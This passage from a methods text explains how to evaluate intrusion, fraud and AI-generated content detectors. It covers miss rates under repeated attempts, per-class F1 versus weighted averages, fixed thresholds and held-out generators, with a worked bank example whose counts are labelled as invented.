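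Repeated attempts make a small miss rate more serious. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^k$$

If a detector misses 1% of attacks and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 3% for three attempts, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. A detector that catches all 300 test attacks could still have this miss rate, which would give someone who tries 100 times a 63% chance of getting through. To be 95% confident that this chance is below 5%, the tester would need about 5,800 independent attacks without a miss.

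Independence between attempts is a strong assumption here as well. Many detectors always give the same answer to the same input, so submitting one blocked payment 100 times achieves nothing. Suppose 1% of attackers know a method that always works and the rest know none. The average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but after 100 attempts each, only 1% of the attackers have succeeded, rather than the 63% expected if attempts were independent. Attackers who learn from each failure, however, can succeed more often than independence would predict. A tester should therefore count successes per attacker as well as per attempt, and state how many attempts the system allows before it locks an account.

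### Averages that hide weak classes

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested three detectors on traffic from internet-connected devices. One of them, a neural network they call a CNN, had a weighted average F1 of 0.992 before any attack. Its results for individual classes vary far more than that suggests:

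| Traffic | Test samples | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Port scan | 88,270 | 0.999 |
| Harmless traffic | 66,299 | 0.985 |
| UDP flood | 142 | 0.343 |
| ARP spoofing | 1 | 0.041 |
| Weighted average of all 12 classes | 246,283 | 0.992 |

The weighted average counts each class by its number of samples. UDP floods are less than 0.06% of the samples, so the average would barely change if the detector missed all of them. The unweighted average of the 12 classes is 0.857, which is a better warning of poor detection on rare classes. But it gives one twelfth of the weight to ARP spoofing, which has only one test case. The F1 of 0.041 for that class is consistent with the detector finding the one case and raising about 47 false alarms.

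Losses under attack are just as uneven. Raj and colleagues report that F1 fell by up to 78% for reconnaissance, where an intruder scans a network for weaknesses, but by only 0.04% for brute-force attacks, which guess passwords. An average across attack types can therefore be misleading. The results are also weak evidence of what real intruders could do, because the adversarial attacks changed only feature vectors.

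F1 also combines missed attacks and false alarms into one score. Raj and colleagues found that the F1 for harmless traffic fell most when the perturbation budget was 0.1, from nearly 1 to about 0.2 for both neural networks. The detectors could have accepted attacks as harmless, flagged harmless traffic, or both, and a security team would need to know which. Intruders also have little reason to alter other people's harmless traffic, so errors on altered harmless traffic matter less than errors on altered attacks.

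An average detection rate over attack types applies to future attacks only if they come in the same mixture as the test set. Suppose a bank detects 99% of frauds that change the amount and 40% of frauds that change the timing, and timing frauds make up only 1% of its test set. Its average detection rate is 98.4%, but the rate will fall towards 40% as fraudsters learn that changing the timing works better and switch to it. The bank should therefore publish the detection rate and number of cases for each type, and treat the lowest well-measured rate as the one an informed attacker will face.

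### A test design

A developer can guard against all of these errors in one test, if the data are split before anyone generates attacks:

1. Reserve at least two generators for testing, preferably of different kinds. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* reports results separately for two held-out generators that share a model family with part of its detector, which is a sensible precaution.
2. Reserve genuine inputs from a source or period that the training data don't cover. Keep all versions of one original attack on the same side of the split.
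3. Choose the threshold on separate genuine inputs, at a false positive rate that the system can afford, and then leave it alone. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) sets its thresholds on validation data and uses them unchanged for images from both familiar and unseen generators.
4. Pass some genuine inputs through each generator as a control.
5. Add real attacks wherever they exist, and keep them out of training.
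6. Report counts and 95% intervals for every generator and attack type.

The fixed threshold in step 3 prevents a developer from quietly accepting more false alarms to raise the detection rate on a new generator. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese text, compares detectors at a 1% false positive rate. A simple detector based on word probabilities had 58.5% accuracy on fully generated text and 52.5% on text that a model had lightly rewritten. A looser threshold would catch more of the rewritten text, but it would also flag more human writing as generated.

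For a bank that set its threshold at a 0.1% false positive rate, the results might look like this (the counts are invented):

| Test inputs | Flagged | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks, training generator | 495 of 500 | 99% | 97.7–99.7% |
| Synthetic attacks, held-out generator | 360 of 500 | 72% | 68–76% |
| Real attacks that changed the amount | 33 of 40 | 82.5% | 67–93% |
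| Real attacks that changed the timing | 6 of 20 | 30% | 12–54% |
| Genuine payments | 110 of 100,000 | 0.11% | 0.09–0.13% |
| Genuine payments passed through the training generator | 45 of 1,000 | 4.5% | 3.3–6.0% |

If the bank reported only the first row, it would claim a detection rate of 99%. The last row shows that genuine payments are about 40 times more likely to be flagged after passing through the generator, so part of that 99% comes from the detector responding to traces the generator leaves. The detector also has a serious weakness against changes in timing. Twenty cases are too few for a precise detection rate, but enough to show that the rate is far below 99%.

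The real attacks are also a biased sample, because a fraud enters the bank's records only if somebody discovers it. Frauds that the old detector blocked were probably easy to detect. Frauds that customers reported later are a better test of what the detector misses, so the bank should count them separately.
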